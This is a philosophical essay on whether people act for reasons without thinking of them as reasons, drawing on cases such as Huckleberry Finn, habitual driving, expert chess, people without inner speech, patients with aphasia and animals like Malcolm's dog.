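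Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way reject the taking condition and think they can explain the absurdity without it. On their view, the aim of reasoning is to arrive at fitting attitudes, such as true beliefs. Someone who makes an inference she judges to be bad is then like someone who tries to unlock a door with a key she knows is the wrong one. *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough* disputes this explanation. The key comparison leaves something out, because we can at least imagine a person absent-mindedly trying the wrong key.

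Ordinary inferences also give reason to doubt the condition. Boghossian himself acknowledges that the conclusion about the wet streets seems to come immediately, without a separate state of taking the premises to support it. He also discusses Jack, a child playing hide and seek, who sees where Jill has left her bicycle and works out where she is hiding. Jack may never have thought about whether one thing supports another.

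Wright (2012) recommends dropping the taking condition. So does *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, according to which inference requires only the right kind of causal dependence between a person's representations of the premises and the conclusion. This avoids the regress, but Davidson's account already has trouble specifying "the right kind" of causation. Dropping the condition therefore doesn't by itself explain how inferring a conclusion differs from a thought merely triggering it. But if Jack can infer without meeting the condition, it is harder to insist that Pete must meet a similar one to take an umbrella for a reason.

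### Responding to a reason without the concept

Silverstein gives an example that seems to support the requirement. A man with an extreme fear of fire hears an alarm, panics and sprints for the exit. The alarm is a good reason to leave, and he leaves because of it, but Silverstein denies that he is acting for that reason. The man responds to the alarm without responding to the fact that it justifies leaving. If people can respond to that fact only by thinking of the alarm as a reason, then nobody acts for a reason without thinking of it as one.

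Silverstein rejects this conclusion and considers two ways to avoid it. One comes from Setiya, who denies that acting for a reason involves responding to a justification. In his example, a man runs out of his burning house, leaving his family inside. When someone challenges him, he agrees that the danger to himself doesn't justify running away, but says it is the reason for which he is running. He knows that the danger explains his action.

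Silverstein thinks that if people can act for reasons without being able to respond to justifications, it is a mystery why all the creatures we know that act for reasons are also open to criticism for acting for bad ones. But anyone who thinks three-year-olds act for reasons may deny that three-year-olds are open to such criticism.

David Velleman keeps the link between acting for a reason and responding to a justification, but denies that the agent has to think of it as a justification. Someone can have thoughts about Superman while knowing him only as Clark Kent. Similarly, Velleman thinks, an agent can respond to what makes something a reason by noticing that it would make the action intelligible. Silverstein points out that this works only if making an action intelligible and justifying it are the same thing, just as Clark Kent is Superman. So he argues that the following claims can't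 all be true:

- People sometimes act for reasons without thinking of them as justifications.
- Acting for a reason requires responding to its apparent justifying force.
- Justifying force can't be identified with anything describable in non-normative terms.

Silverstein would rather give up the claim about justifying force than the claim about how people act. His evidence is that he can know what he has most reason to do and still deliberate about what to do, and that he often acts against his own judgement. This is good evidence against the view that people do only what they judge best, but weaker evidence against the guise of reasons, because someone who has another drink against her better judgement presumably still sees some reason to have it.

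### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck was raised to believe that helping Jim means stealing from Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm. His conscience torments him until he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. He meets two armed men looking for runaways, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them, finds that he can't, and says the man is white. When they decide to check, he pretends to want their help with his sick family. They suspect smallpox and keep away. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong and blames his own weakness.

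In a 1974 article, Jonathan Bennett described the episode as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck's conscience gives him principles and arguments for turning Jim in, while only an unreasoned emotional pull holds him back. Bennett is glad that sympathy wins, but on his reading Huck has no reasons to set against those of his conscience.

Arpaly disagrees in her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*. Huck has spent a long time with Jim, whose hopes and worries are much like his own. He has come to see Jim as a person, though he has never explicitly concluded this, and that is largely why he can't betray him. Jim's being a person is also what makes it right to help him, so Arpaly thinks Huck acts for a moral reason without recognising it as one.

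Huck's behaviour favours Arpaly's reading. If he had simply been unable to get the words out, he would have said nothing. Instead he invents a story that plays on the men's fears. Bennett could reply that sympathy also makes people inventive. It does, but Huck's sympathy is a response to Jim and to what would happen to him, so it is not clear why acting from sympathy should exclude acting for a reason.

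Huck's story, as Twain tells it, doesn't refute the guise of reasons, even in the belief version. Huck thinks that helping Jim is wrong, but he could still think that there is something to be said for it, for instance that Jim trusts him. The story does count against the view that people act for reasons only when they judge their action to be right. If Arpaly's reading is correct, it also counts against the view that people can act for moral reasons only if they recognise them as moral.

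To refute the belief version, we need a stricter Huck, who has learned to regard fellow feeling for a slave as a mere temptation and sincerely denies that Jim's trust counts for anything. He could still tell the same clever lie for Jim's sake. It is hard to deny that he lies for a reason, and insisting that he secretly believes what he denies would be ad hoc. The seeming version can survive this case, since Jim's trust might seem to Huck to count even though he believes it doesn't. But if our only evidence for this seeming is that he helps Jim, the seeming explains very little. Schlosser's account also has trouble, because the stricter Huck wouldn't offer Jim's trust as a justification.

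The following table applies each requirement to Pete, to the stricter Huck and to someone with no concept of a reason.

| What the agent must do | Does Pete act for a reason? | Does the stricter Huck? | Could someone with no concept of a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the consideration as a reason and be moved by this | Only if the recognition can be a standing attitude | No | No |
| Believe that it is a reason | Yes, if being disposed to agree is enough | No | No |
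| Have it seem to be a reason | Perhaps, if it can seem so without a conscious thought | Perhaps | Only if the seeming doesn't require the concept |
| Be disposed to justify the action by it, with this disposition helping to cause the action | Yes | No | Only in Schlosser's weaker senses |
| Respond to what in fact justifies, under any description | Yes | Yes, on Arpaly's reading | Yes |

A person can have the concept of a reason without the word. A small child who won't touch the stove and says "hot" when someone asks why may already be starting to justify what she does. But suppose someone without the concept comes in from the rain because she hates getting wet. On most of these requirements, she does no better than the radio man. Yet she minds the rain, while he doesn't care whether the radio is on. If caring is what was missing in his case, his example doesn't show that she also needs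 the concept of a reason.

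## Are habits and skilled performances done for reasons?

A driver is talking to her passenger when a ball rolls into the road from between two parked cars. She brakes before thinking. If her passenger asks why, she will say that a child might have been running after the ball. But she has been driving for twenty years, so perhaps her foot moved just because of practice, and not for that reason.

Ryle thinks that drill, or mere repetition, produces habits, in which each performance is a replica of the ones before it. Training, which produces skills, includes some drill but also gets pupils to use their own judgement. A well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but Ryle wouldn't call it intelligent, because he reserves that word for performers who are ready to correct their lapses, build on their successes and learn from the examples of others. Likewise, a child who can only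 recite her multiplication tables from beginning to end has barely begun to learn them. She should also be able to use them to work out how many toes six people have.

A skilled performance needn't be slow or hesitant. Bäckström and Gustafsson quote Ryle's description of an expert tennis player, who thinks by attending to the game and applying what he has learned to new situations. He would have to stop playing only if thinking meant reflecting, which is a narrower sense of the word. The driver can also pass Ryle's test. Suppose she brakes hard for a ball but only eases off for a plastic bag. She also glances at the gap between the parked cars and drives more slowly past the next row. She is applying what she has learned about balls and children. A driver who stamps on the brake whenever anything moves is more like the seal.

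Ryle's contrast is too sharp, though, because many habits don't produce replicas. Pete, acting from habit, goes to the kitchen if his umbrella is there. Felletti (2023), in *Habitual Actions and Intentionality*, argues that habits and skills explain different aspects of what people do, so a single action can involve both. Jan's habit explains why he cycles to school every day, and his skill at riding a bicycle explains how he can. Similarly, the driver's skill explains how she stops so smoothly, but not why she stops.

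### Explaining an action by a habit

In *Habits in action*, Pollard (2002) defines habitual actions as repeated, automatic (not involving deliberating or trying) and under the agent's control. Control distinguishes them from reflexes and heartbeats. A British driver who keeps to the left after leaving the ferry in Calais can't excuse himself by calling it a habit, because he could have overridden it. Pollard thinks Davidson's followers wrongly equate acting rationally with acting for a reason. In his view, people often act rationally out of habit without acting for a reason.

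According to *Explaining Actions With Habits* (2006), when people say that a woman put the kettle on out of habit, they are referring to something she regularly does in such circumstances, which has become automatic through repetition. This explanation doesn't mention any belief or desire, but it doesn't rule them out. She may also have put the kettle on because she wanted tea.

Defenders of the causal theory say that something like this is true of habitual actions generally. On their view, the driver has a standing desire not to hit anyone and a standing belief that children run after balls. Seeing the ball activates both, and a well-practised motor routine moves her foot. Neil Roughley argues that a ringing alarm can similarly trigger an intention to get up, without any decision. His evidence is what the person in bed would think if someone tried to dissuade her, perhaps that she would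 be late for work. Felletti replies that the interruption may itself make her think about work. Felletti is right that someone's thoughts when interrupted are poor evidence of what was moving her before, but this leaves the causal theory unproven rather than refuted.

Slips give Felletti a better argument. On a Sunday morning, Evelyn decides to take bus 54 to a park outside the city, but she absent-mindedly gets on bus 32, which she takes to work on weekdays. Felletti's argument is roughly this:

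1. If an intention causes an action in a non-deviant way, the action is intentional.
2. Evelyn doesn't get on bus 32 intentionally.
3. So no intention causes her to get on it in a non-deviant way.
4. Getting on bus 32 is a habitual action.
5. So intentions don't cause all habitual actions in this way.

A causalist could say that Evelyn's surroundings triggered an intention to get on bus 32. Felletti objects that Evelyn would then have two incompatible plans, which would make her irrational, whereas she is only distracted. This objection isn't decisive, since people can have incompatible plans without noticing, for example when they accept two dinner invitations for the same evening. Still, saying that Evelyn intended to take bus 32 seems ad hoc if our only evidence is that she took it.

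Even if habit alone put Evelyn on bus 32 on Sunday, that doesn't show that habit alone puts her on it on Monday, when it takes her where she wants to go. If she heard at breakfast on Monday that her office was closed, she would probably stay at home, so her wish to get to work may well have some effect on weekdays. Felletti claims only that some habitual actions don't require intentions, and she suggests that habitual actions are controlled but not intentional. Kalis and Ometto disagree about many of these actions, arguing that a substantial subset of habitual behaviour is both intentional and done for reasons. Evelyn's slip is compatible with their view.

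Felletti says that drivers stop at red lights out of habit but brake intentionally to let a pedestrian cross. Braking for a ball in the road seems closer to braking for the pedestrian. Felletti ties habits to specific situations that a person has met many times, and few drivers have often braked for balls. Pressing the pedal may be habitual, but repetition alone doesn't explain why a driver presses it for something she has rarely seen in the road. Her braking is easier to explain if she knows that children run after balls.

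### Habits with nothing to be said for them

In *Mindlessness*, Di Nucci (2013) describes an old man who takes his umbrella even when it isn't raining. Unlike Pete, the old man doesn't respond to the clouds. Di Nucci thinks the habit is sensible, because carrying an umbrella on some mild days takes less effort than checking the weather every morning, and forecasts can be wrong. He holds that most mindless actions are fully intentional and rational.

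The habit's convenience is a good reason to have it, but it needn't be the old man's reason for taking his umbrella today. *Habitual agency* (Owens 2017) uses Joseph Raz's distinction between complying with a reason and conforming to it. Someone complies with a reason if her awareness of it moves her, and conforms to it if she does what it is a reason to do. A person who habitually follows a wise parent's advice may conform to the reasons behind the advice without knowing what they are. If the old man only conforms to the reasons for his habit, he may be acting sensibly without acting for those reasons.

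Owens thinks people can act intentionally out of habit even when they see nothing good in what they do. In his example, Chris arrives at a beach in his swimming trunks and finds that most people there are naked. He is proud of his body and wouldn't be embarrassed to undress, but he thinks "I don't go naked in public" and keeps his trunks on. He has to choose, so this isn't a reflex, but he doesn't consider whether there is anything good about keeping them on.

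Owens contrasts habits with policies. If someone runs every day to live longer, and then learns that running is likely to give her a seizure, it no longer makes sense for her to run as a matter of policy. But someone with a habit of taking a daily walk may have walked on Monday because it was sunny and on Wednesday to get away from a family row, so her habit doesn't depend on one reason and may outlast all of them. Owens thinks she can even then walk intentionally out of habit, provided she doesn't think the habit itself is worthless.

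Owens thinks that people who act out of habit don't treat the habit as counting in favour of what they do. If so, "I don't go naked in public" isn't Chris's reason, even though he would probably say it if someone asked. He would then be rather like Quinn's radio man, except that he would presumably drop his habit if he came to think it was a bad one. That difference may be enough to make his choice intentional, but it doesn't give him a reason for which he makes it.

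The driver would be like Chris if she were on a closed test track, knew that an engineer was rolling the balls, and braked anyway. Nothing would count in favor of braking, but Owens could say that she braked intentionally, out of a habit of caution. Owens accepts that habit rarely operates alone, so on an ordinary street, where there is good reason to brake, the driver may do so both out of habit and because a child might appear.

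### Dreyfus and McDowell on absorbed coping

Hubert Dreyfus thought that concepts and reasons play no part in people's most skilful activity. In a 2005 address, he attacked John McDowell's claim that people's conceptual capacities are at work throughout what they perceive and do, calling it an example of "the myth of the mental". According to *Mindedness mindlessness and first person authority*, Dreyfus held that the contents of bodily skills are non-conceptual, non-rational and even non-mental. Cheng, in *Self, Action, and Passivity*, notes that Dreyfus changed the details of his objections several times during his exchange with McDowell.

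Dreyfus first assumed that concepts are general, whereas a skilled or wise person responds to the particular situation. McDowell answered that concepts can be as particular as the situation requires. For example, someone can notice that this hammer is too heavy for this job. In *Response to McDowell*, Dreyfus (2007) accepted that he had misunderstood McDowell on this point.

But Dreyfus still denied that people use concepts when things are going well. A carpenter notices that a hammer is too heavy when it gives him trouble, and otherwise he just hammers. Someone leaving a room fits her hand to the doorknob without seeing it *as* a doorknob. McDowell thinks conceptual capacities are at work even then, because what she sees and does is available for her to think about, whether or not she thinks about it. Dreyfus called this a category mistake, because people exercise a capacity on particular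 occasions, and it doesn't follow that the capacity is at work the rest of the time.

Dreyfus is right that having a capacity isn't the same as using it. A cook who speaks French needn't be using her French when she chops onions. But some capacities work without any effort or attention, and most people who can read can't look at a stop sign without reading it. So McDowell's claim makes sense, but he still needs to show that using a doorknob is more like reading the sign than like chopping onions. The driver treats a ball differently from a plastic bag, which may help McDowell's case, but a dog could learn to do the same, and McDowell doesn't think dogs have the relevant concepts.

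Dreyfus also argued that skilled people lose themselves in what they are doing. McDowell held that there is always an "I do" in action, even when people aren't paying attention. Dreyfus disagreed, citing Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote that when he runs after a streetcar, there is no "I". Dreyfus had also heard a chess grandmaster say that when he is very short of time, he sometimes finds his arm making a move before he can take in the position.

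Like Anscombe, McDowell thinks that people know what they are doing without observing themselves, so he didn't mean that Sartre watches himself run. In one of his examples, a woman walking across a park catches a frisbee on the spur of the moment. She doesn't work out where to put her hands, but she understands what she is doing as catching this. If asked why she caught it, she could at least say that she just felt like it. Sartre could presumably have said that he was running for the streetcar. He may not have felt like a subject at the time, but he could still have known what he was doing.

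Dreyfus objected that McDowell leaves only two options, a meaningless bodily movement or something a subject does for a reason. He preferred Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea of motor intentionality, in which the body responds to the situation, and can succeed or fail, without a subject directing it. But he granted that an "I" always plans and initiates an overall action such as going for a walk. So Dreyfus and McDowell can agree that a woman leaves the room for a reason, and disagree only about whether she also turns the doorknob for a reason.

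The driver is a harder case because she didn't plan to brake. For Dreyfus, the ball may simply draw her foot to the pedal, so she is driving home for a reason but not braking for one. For McDowell, the ball is her reason for braking, and she can say so. But her answer supports his view only if it expresses something she knew while she was braking, since the shopper who praised her stockings also had an answer.

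### Fluent agency

In a 2009 essay, *Practical Competence and Fluent Agency*, Railton accepts that skilled people often act without reflecting, but thinks they can still be responding to reasons. He calls this fluent agency. Like Arpaly and Schroeder, he thinks deliberation itself depends on such responses, but he puts more emphasis on competence, which people acquire through experience and can have to varying degrees. On his view, the driver can be competent at responding to hazards, and exercises that competence by braking for the ball.

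Fluency alone doesn't show that someone is responding to a reason. A man may edge away from a stranger of another race as smoothly as the driver brakes. He may have a bad reason, or he may have none and be moved only by an association he has picked up. To find out which, we would have to see what he does when circumstances change.

Even if the driver brakes for a reason, she may have no reason for pressing the pedal in exactly the way she does. Luthra (2013), in *Embodied Rational Agency*, argues that non-rational capacities determine many details of skilled action. A violinist generally can't inspect the processes that control her fingers, and to acquire them she has to practice, not just understand what her fingers should do. If a finger lands in the wrong place, she is clumsy rather than irrational. But Luthra thinks she still controls her playing through these capacities. She can take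 pride in them, and when they fail she may owe the other players an apology.

The same seems true of the driver. She can brake because a child might be following the ball, even if she lifts her heel first for no particular reason. Similarly, someone can write a letter for a reason without having a reason for the exact shape of every loop.

### Attention in putting and dribbling

Dreyfus also argued that attention spoils skilled performance. His example was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who became unable to make easy throws to first base, apparently because he had started thinking about how to throw. Dreyfus reasoned that if people were always implicitly monitoring what they did, paying attention wouldn't make them worse. McDowell suggested that Knoblauch had begun to treat parts of the throw as separate things to do. Dreyfus found this convincing, but he still thought normal monitoring,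 even noticing that things are going well, can break an expert's flow.

In an experiment that Sian Beilock and colleagues published in 2002, experienced golfers putted more accurately while listening for a particular tone than while attending to their swing and saying "stop" when they finished it. In a second experiment published that year, the researchers had right-footed footballers dribble through a line of cones, either while listening for a particular word or while keeping track of which side of their foot had last touched the ball. Experienced players using their right foot did better while listening for the word. Novices did better while attending to their foot, and so did experienced players when they used their weaker left foot.

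Di Nucci thinks that findings like these challenge the common-sense view that it is best to think before acting. He also cites Beilock's evidence that expert golfers putt better when short of time. The results suggest that experts can harm their performance by attending to the details of their movements. But a footballer who is listening for a word can still think about where to go next. The experiments also measured how well people performed, not why they acted as they did. Presumably the golfers aimed at the target because the experimenters had asked them to, whether or not they were attending to their swing.

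Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, raises further doubts about such experiments in her 2016 book *Thought in Action*. Golfers don't normally announce the end of their swing, so doing this may be more distracting than thinking about the swing in their usual way. They also have less at stake in a laboratory than in a tournament, so they may not try as hard.

### Chess with little time to think

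Chess may be a better test, because it is hard to play a good move without some grasp of what it achieves. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe asking Julio Kaplan, an international master, to play a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan still more than held his own over a series of games. The brothers thought this showed that he could play well without analysing the position.

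This is impressive, but it involved only one player. Without similar games in which Kaplan had nothing to add up, we can't tell how much the adding affected his play. Adding may also have been the wrong kind of distraction. Trevor Robbins and colleagues found in 1996 that keeping players from silently talking to themselves didn't make them choose worse moves, but tapping keys on a keypad did, and so did producing random letters, which takes a lot of attention. So a player may not need inner speech to choose a move but may still need to pay attention and visualise the board.

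Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon (1996) studied matches in which the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once, and so had much less time for each move. He performed at a rating of about 2650, compared with about 2750 in ordinary tournaments. They concluded that recognising familiar patterns matters much more than looking ahead. But a 100-point difference isn't trivial, since the stronger player would be expected to score about 64% against the weaker one.

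Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a computer to count serious mistakes by 23 grandmasters. The players made about seven per thousand moves in rapid games and about five in slow ones. Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) asked players to think aloud about positions with a clear best move, and compared the first move they mentioned with the one they finally chose. Both stronger and weaker players improved on their first idea. However, they might not have played that first idea if they had been in a hurry, and positions of this kind may reward calculation more than most.

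Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) quote a critic who says that the theory of expertise Dreyfus developed with his brother Hubert is inconsistent with evidence going back to Adriaan de Groot's research in the 1940s. De Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found that even very strong players consider how the game might continue. This counts against the claim that experts never analyse, but the brothers could still be right about games played at five seconds a move.

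None of this research directly tests whether players make fast moves for reasons. A player who blunders after two seconds may have moved her knight to attack the queen and overlooked her opponent's reply. We could test this by giving her the position again with the queen elsewhere and everything around the knight unchanged. If she still made the same move, attacking the queen probably wasn't her reason.

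### Thinking while acting

*The Roles of Intuition & Reflection in Skill & Expertise* quotes Dreyfus as measuring skill by how well someone acts in situations that might once have been problems but no longer are. Montero objects to this picture, partly because experts keep setting themselves new problems. She thinks people can plan, monitor and think about their actions while performing at their best. Some of her evidence is performers' reports of their experience, including her own as a dancer. Such reports can be wrong, but Dreyfus relies on similar ones from athletes who say they play out of their heads.

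Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain (2016) propose that skilled action usually combines automatic and cognitive control. Practice lets people think less about the details of their movements and more about the situation and their goals. They also rely more on cognitive control when conditions are difficult. This could explain why the experienced footballers did better when they attended to their left foot but not when they attended to their right.

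The driver brakes quickly, but she may still have time to think first. In a 2000 review, Marc Green estimated that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expect a signal and about 1.5 seconds when something surprising enters their path. The word "child" could cross her mind in that time, although it may not have. Her earlier thoughts may matter more. If she had seen children playing further up the street, thought about them, and moved her foot over the brake, she could stop for the ball without further thought.

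## Can people without inner speech, and animals, act for reasons?

If the driver thought about the children further up the street, she may not have done so in words. People differ a great deal in how much they talk to themselves silently, and some say they never do. If acting for a reason required inner speech, these people would seldom or never act for reasons, and neither would animals.

### How much people talk to themselves

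The psychologist Russell Hurlburt studies inner experience with a method called descriptive experience sampling. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random moments and note what was in their minds just before each beep. An interviewer then questions them, trying not to suggest answers. In 2008 Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt published results from 30 students, who reported inner speech at about a quarter of the beeps on average. Some students never reported it, while others reported it at most beeps.

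About 22% of reports gathered by this method fit what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, according to *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (Nedergaard and Lupyan, 2024). People say they were thinking something definite, but without words, images or any other symbols. One participant was wondering whether her friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, and experienced the question as a single whole.

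Someone can lack inner speech without lacking occurrent thought. A person with no inner voice could still have the wordless thought that it is going to rain as she picks up her umbrella. She could even rehearse her reasons, for instance by picturing herself arriving soaked. Her case shows that people can act on reasons without first putting them into words, but not that they can do so without consciously thinking of them.

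Nedergaard and Lupyan tested whether having little inner speech affects what people can do. From 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about their inner lives, they recruited 47 who reported a lot of inner speech and 46 who reported little or none. The participants memorised lists of five words, judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed, alternated between adding three to one number and subtracting three from the next, and decided whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

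| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in the right position, out of five (unrelated words) | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Rhymes recognised when the names had similar spellings | 92% | 84% |
| Correct answers when alternating sums without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct judgements about the silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% |

Of the four tasks, only memory and rhyming showed statistically reliable differences. People usually take longer to tell two cats apart than to tell a cat from a dog, perhaps because the word "cat" makes the two cats seem more alike. If so, the effect should be weaker in people with less inner speech, but it was the same in both groups.

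Among people who said they had talked out loud during the memory or rhyming task, those with less inner speech did about as well as those with more. This suggests that inner speech helps people keep the sounds of words in mind, and that talking out loud works just as well. The study was fairly small, though, and all four non-native English speakers were in the group with less inner speech, which may have slightly lowered that group's scores on English words.

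The alternating sums are the most relevant task here. When there is no cue, the participant has to subtract *because* she has just added. People with little inner speech kept track of the alternation about as well as everyone else. Some of them talked out loud, and Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024) that others tapped their index finger for one kind of problem and their middle finger for the other. They may have needed some way to remember what they had just done, but it didn't have to be an inner voice.

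Nedergaard and Lupyan call the absence of inner speech "anendophasia". Critics doubt that they have found anyone with no inner speech. Many people in their low-inner-speech group reported having some, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether such people produce less of it or merely notice it less. Lind argued in 2025 that nobody has shown that anendophasia exists. In *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026), Hurlburt argues that anendophasia is a kind of experience and not a theoretical construct, so psychologists should aim to describe it faithfully, which is different from validating a measure of it. If he is right, a poor score on a rhyming task is at best indirect evidence that someone has no inner voice.

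We can answer the question about reasons without settling this dispute. Even people with an inner voice seem to spend much of the day without using it. If they acted for reasons only while talking to themselves, they would do many things for no reason, including most of their driving and cooking. Someone who thinks that acting for reasons requires inner speech could reply that people talk to themselves more than they notice, but would need evidence for this other than people's own reports.

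In Nedergaard and Lupyan's study, people who reported more inner speech also guessed that it was more common in others. A philosopher with a lot of inner speech may likewise assume that everybody reasons in words, and find it hard to imagine any other way of thinking.

### Reasoning after losing language

People with severe aphasia have lost much of their language through brain damage, usually from a stroke. They provide a more direct test of whether reasoning depends on language. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three such men, S.A., S.O. and P.R. When the men heard a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" and had to choose between two pictures in which the man and the lion swapped roles, they did no better than someone guessing.

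Order also matters in arithmetic, since 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers, but the men rarely confused these. S.A. got all 40 of these problems right, and the others got 35 and 37. They also understood brackets. Someone who works through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. The men solved 140 of 192 bracket problems, and only seven of their 52 mistakes came from working from left to right. It is natural to say that S.A. multiplies 3 by 2 first because they are in brackets. If so, he does it for a reason, even though he can't understand a simple sentence about a lion.

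Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 that S.A. did well on tests of reasoning about causes and about other people's minds. In a standard test of the second kind, the participant sees that a familiar container has something unexpected inside, and has to work out what someone who hasn't looked will expect to find. Ian Apperly and colleagues describe another patient, PH, in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar* (2006). PH had trouble even with the kinds of sentence people use to say what someone believes, but performed almost perfectly on tests like this one.

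In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) extended this work to logic. They again tested S.A., now aged 78, and also tested G.S., another man with severe aphasia. In one task, the men saw one list of numbers turn into another, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to work out the rule. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, and neither differed significantly from people without aphasia. On a standard test in which people complete a pattern of shapes, both scored about two standard deviations above the average for their age.

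Kean and colleagues also scanned the brains of healthy adults. The areas that process language responded only weakly when people had to discover a rule instead of applying one they knew. These areas responded no more strongly to hard syllogisms than to easy ones. People must use language to read a syllogism, but they seem to use other parts of the brain to work out whether it is valid.

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) draw on results like these in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They argue that language and thought doubly dissociate, meaning people can lose either while keeping the other. They also argue that languages have the features we would expect if their function were to share thoughts efficiently. Watumull disagrees in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*. He thinks language creates thoughts, which people use primarily to communicate with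 themselves.

Someone who agrees with Watumull could say that the strokes cut words off from a deeper system for combining ideas, and that this system is really what language is. Varley and colleagues allow that grammar and arithmetic might share a system that patients can still access through numerals after they can no longer access it through words, and their results don't rule out the deeper system. But on that view, the language that thought requires need not involve English or any sentence a person could say to himself, so the view doesn't support the idea that S.A. must recite his reasons.

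A better objection is that people with aphasia may still have inner speech. In a small pilot study, *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, most participants said they used it often. One of the two who reported using it less often still said he saw words in his head, as if on a teleprompter. The three men in the arithmetic study still understood many single words, so some words may have gone through their heads as they worked. But it is hard to see how words without grammar could express the difference between 59 − 13 and 13 − 59.

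All these patients learned to speak as children, and they may have needed language to learn arithmetic. Kean and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to adults. To know whether a creature that never had language can act for reasons, we have to consider animals and infants.

### Malcolm's dog and Davidson's argument

In an address published in 1973, Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve. It puts its paws on the trunk of the oak and barks up into the branches. Malcolm thought we could correctly say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, but he denied that the dog *has the thought* that the cat went up the oak. This is close to the distinction between a belief and an occurrent thought. Malcolm complained that philosophers who refused to credit animals with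 thinking had confused thinking that something is so with having the thought that it is.

If Malcolm is right, the dog seems to meet the conditions of Davidson's own theory of action, since its desire for the cat and its belief that the cat is up the oak cause it to bark up the tree. But in "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson denies that the dog has any beliefs.

Davidson begins with a problem about what the dog believes. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the same tree the cat climbed last time. Does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? We could ask a person, but with the dog it is hard to know what would count as an answer. Davidson also points out that someone who has a belief about a tree must have many other beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need water and can burn. He doesn't insist on any particular one of these beliefs, but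 if the dog has none like them, we have little reason to say that its belief is about a tree.

Davidson doesn't think these points are enough to show that dogs lack beliefs. His main argument goes as follows.

1. A creature that has any thoughts, including desires and intentions, must have beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of a belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of a belief must have language.
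4. So a creature without language has no thoughts.

Davidson supports the second step with the example of surprise. If he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none, he is surprised. He realises that his belief was false, so he must have some idea of the difference between what he believes and what is true. A dog that finds no cat may be startled, but Davidson would not call this surprise.

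For the third step, he suggests that creatures grasp this difference by communicating with each other. Two people who talk about the same tree can disagree about it, and so discover that the tree may not be as it seems to one of them. He admits that this shows only that communication is enough for having the idea of objective truth. He doesn't know how to prove that it is necessary, but can't think of anything else that would be enough.

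People with aphasia don't refute this argument. PH can predict what someone with a false belief will expect, so he evidently still has the concept of a belief. He presumably acquired that concept when he could talk. Davidson could say that S.A. can still think because he once learned a language.

The second step is the least convincing. Someone who has beliefs should be able to correct them, but the dog can do this without having any idea of what a belief is. If it hears the cat in the maple, it leaves the oak and barks at the maple instead. We could say that it has changed its mind about the cat without supposing that it also thinks about its mind. Davidson can reserve "surprise" for people who notice that their beliefs were false, but then he needs another reason to think that all believers can be surprised.

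We can also partly answer Davidson's question about the oak. If the dog goes back to this oak next time even when it is no longer the oldest tree around, the tree's age probably doesn't matter to the dog. We can't tell some descriptions apart this way, and the dog's belief may be less precise than any English sentence we use to report it. That makes it hard to state exactly what the dog believes, but it doesn't follow that the dog believes nothing.

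### Dretske, Hurley and Glock

In a 2006 essay, "Minimal Rationality", Dretske says that an animal acts for a reason if what it thinks explains what it does. It doesn't have to reason well or think about its reasons. One of his examples is a bird that eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and gets sick. Afterwards it avoids both monarchs and viceroys, which taste fine but look very similar. Dretske thinks the bird avoids viceroys because it mistakes them for something nasty, and this mistake makes sense of what it does. He contrasts the bird, which learned from its own experience to turn away at the sight of such butterflies, with a plant that changes colour in response to its surroundings because of how its species evolved.

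Dretske's account gives learning an important role, but it may not distinguish Pete from his merely conditioned double. The double also reaches for the umbrella stand because of what he has learned about dark skies, so on this account he may have a reason too, although he will reach for the stand even when he is staying indoors.

Susan Hurley requires more flexibility than this, but less than Davidson does. In "Animal Action in the Space of Reasons" (2003), she argues that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality". An animal may be able to use what it knows in some settings but not others, whereas people can use what they know for all sorts of purposes. One of her examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee who had learned numerals. Experimenters offered her two dishes of sweets and gave another chimpanzee whichever dish Sheba pointed to. Sheba got the other dish, so she would have got more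 by pointing to the smaller amount, but she kept pointing to the larger. When the experimenters replaced the sweets with numerals, she pointed to the smaller number.

If Sheba can choose the smaller numeral in order to get more sweets, she has a reason for what she does, even though she can't act on it when she sees the sweets themselves. Hurley thinks an animal that acts for reasons must be able to make mistakes, and its reasons must be coherent to some extent, but it can meet both conditions within a single setting. If so, Davidson's requirement of a large network of beliefs looks too strong. A dog may know quite a lot about trees as places where cats go without knowing that trees burn.

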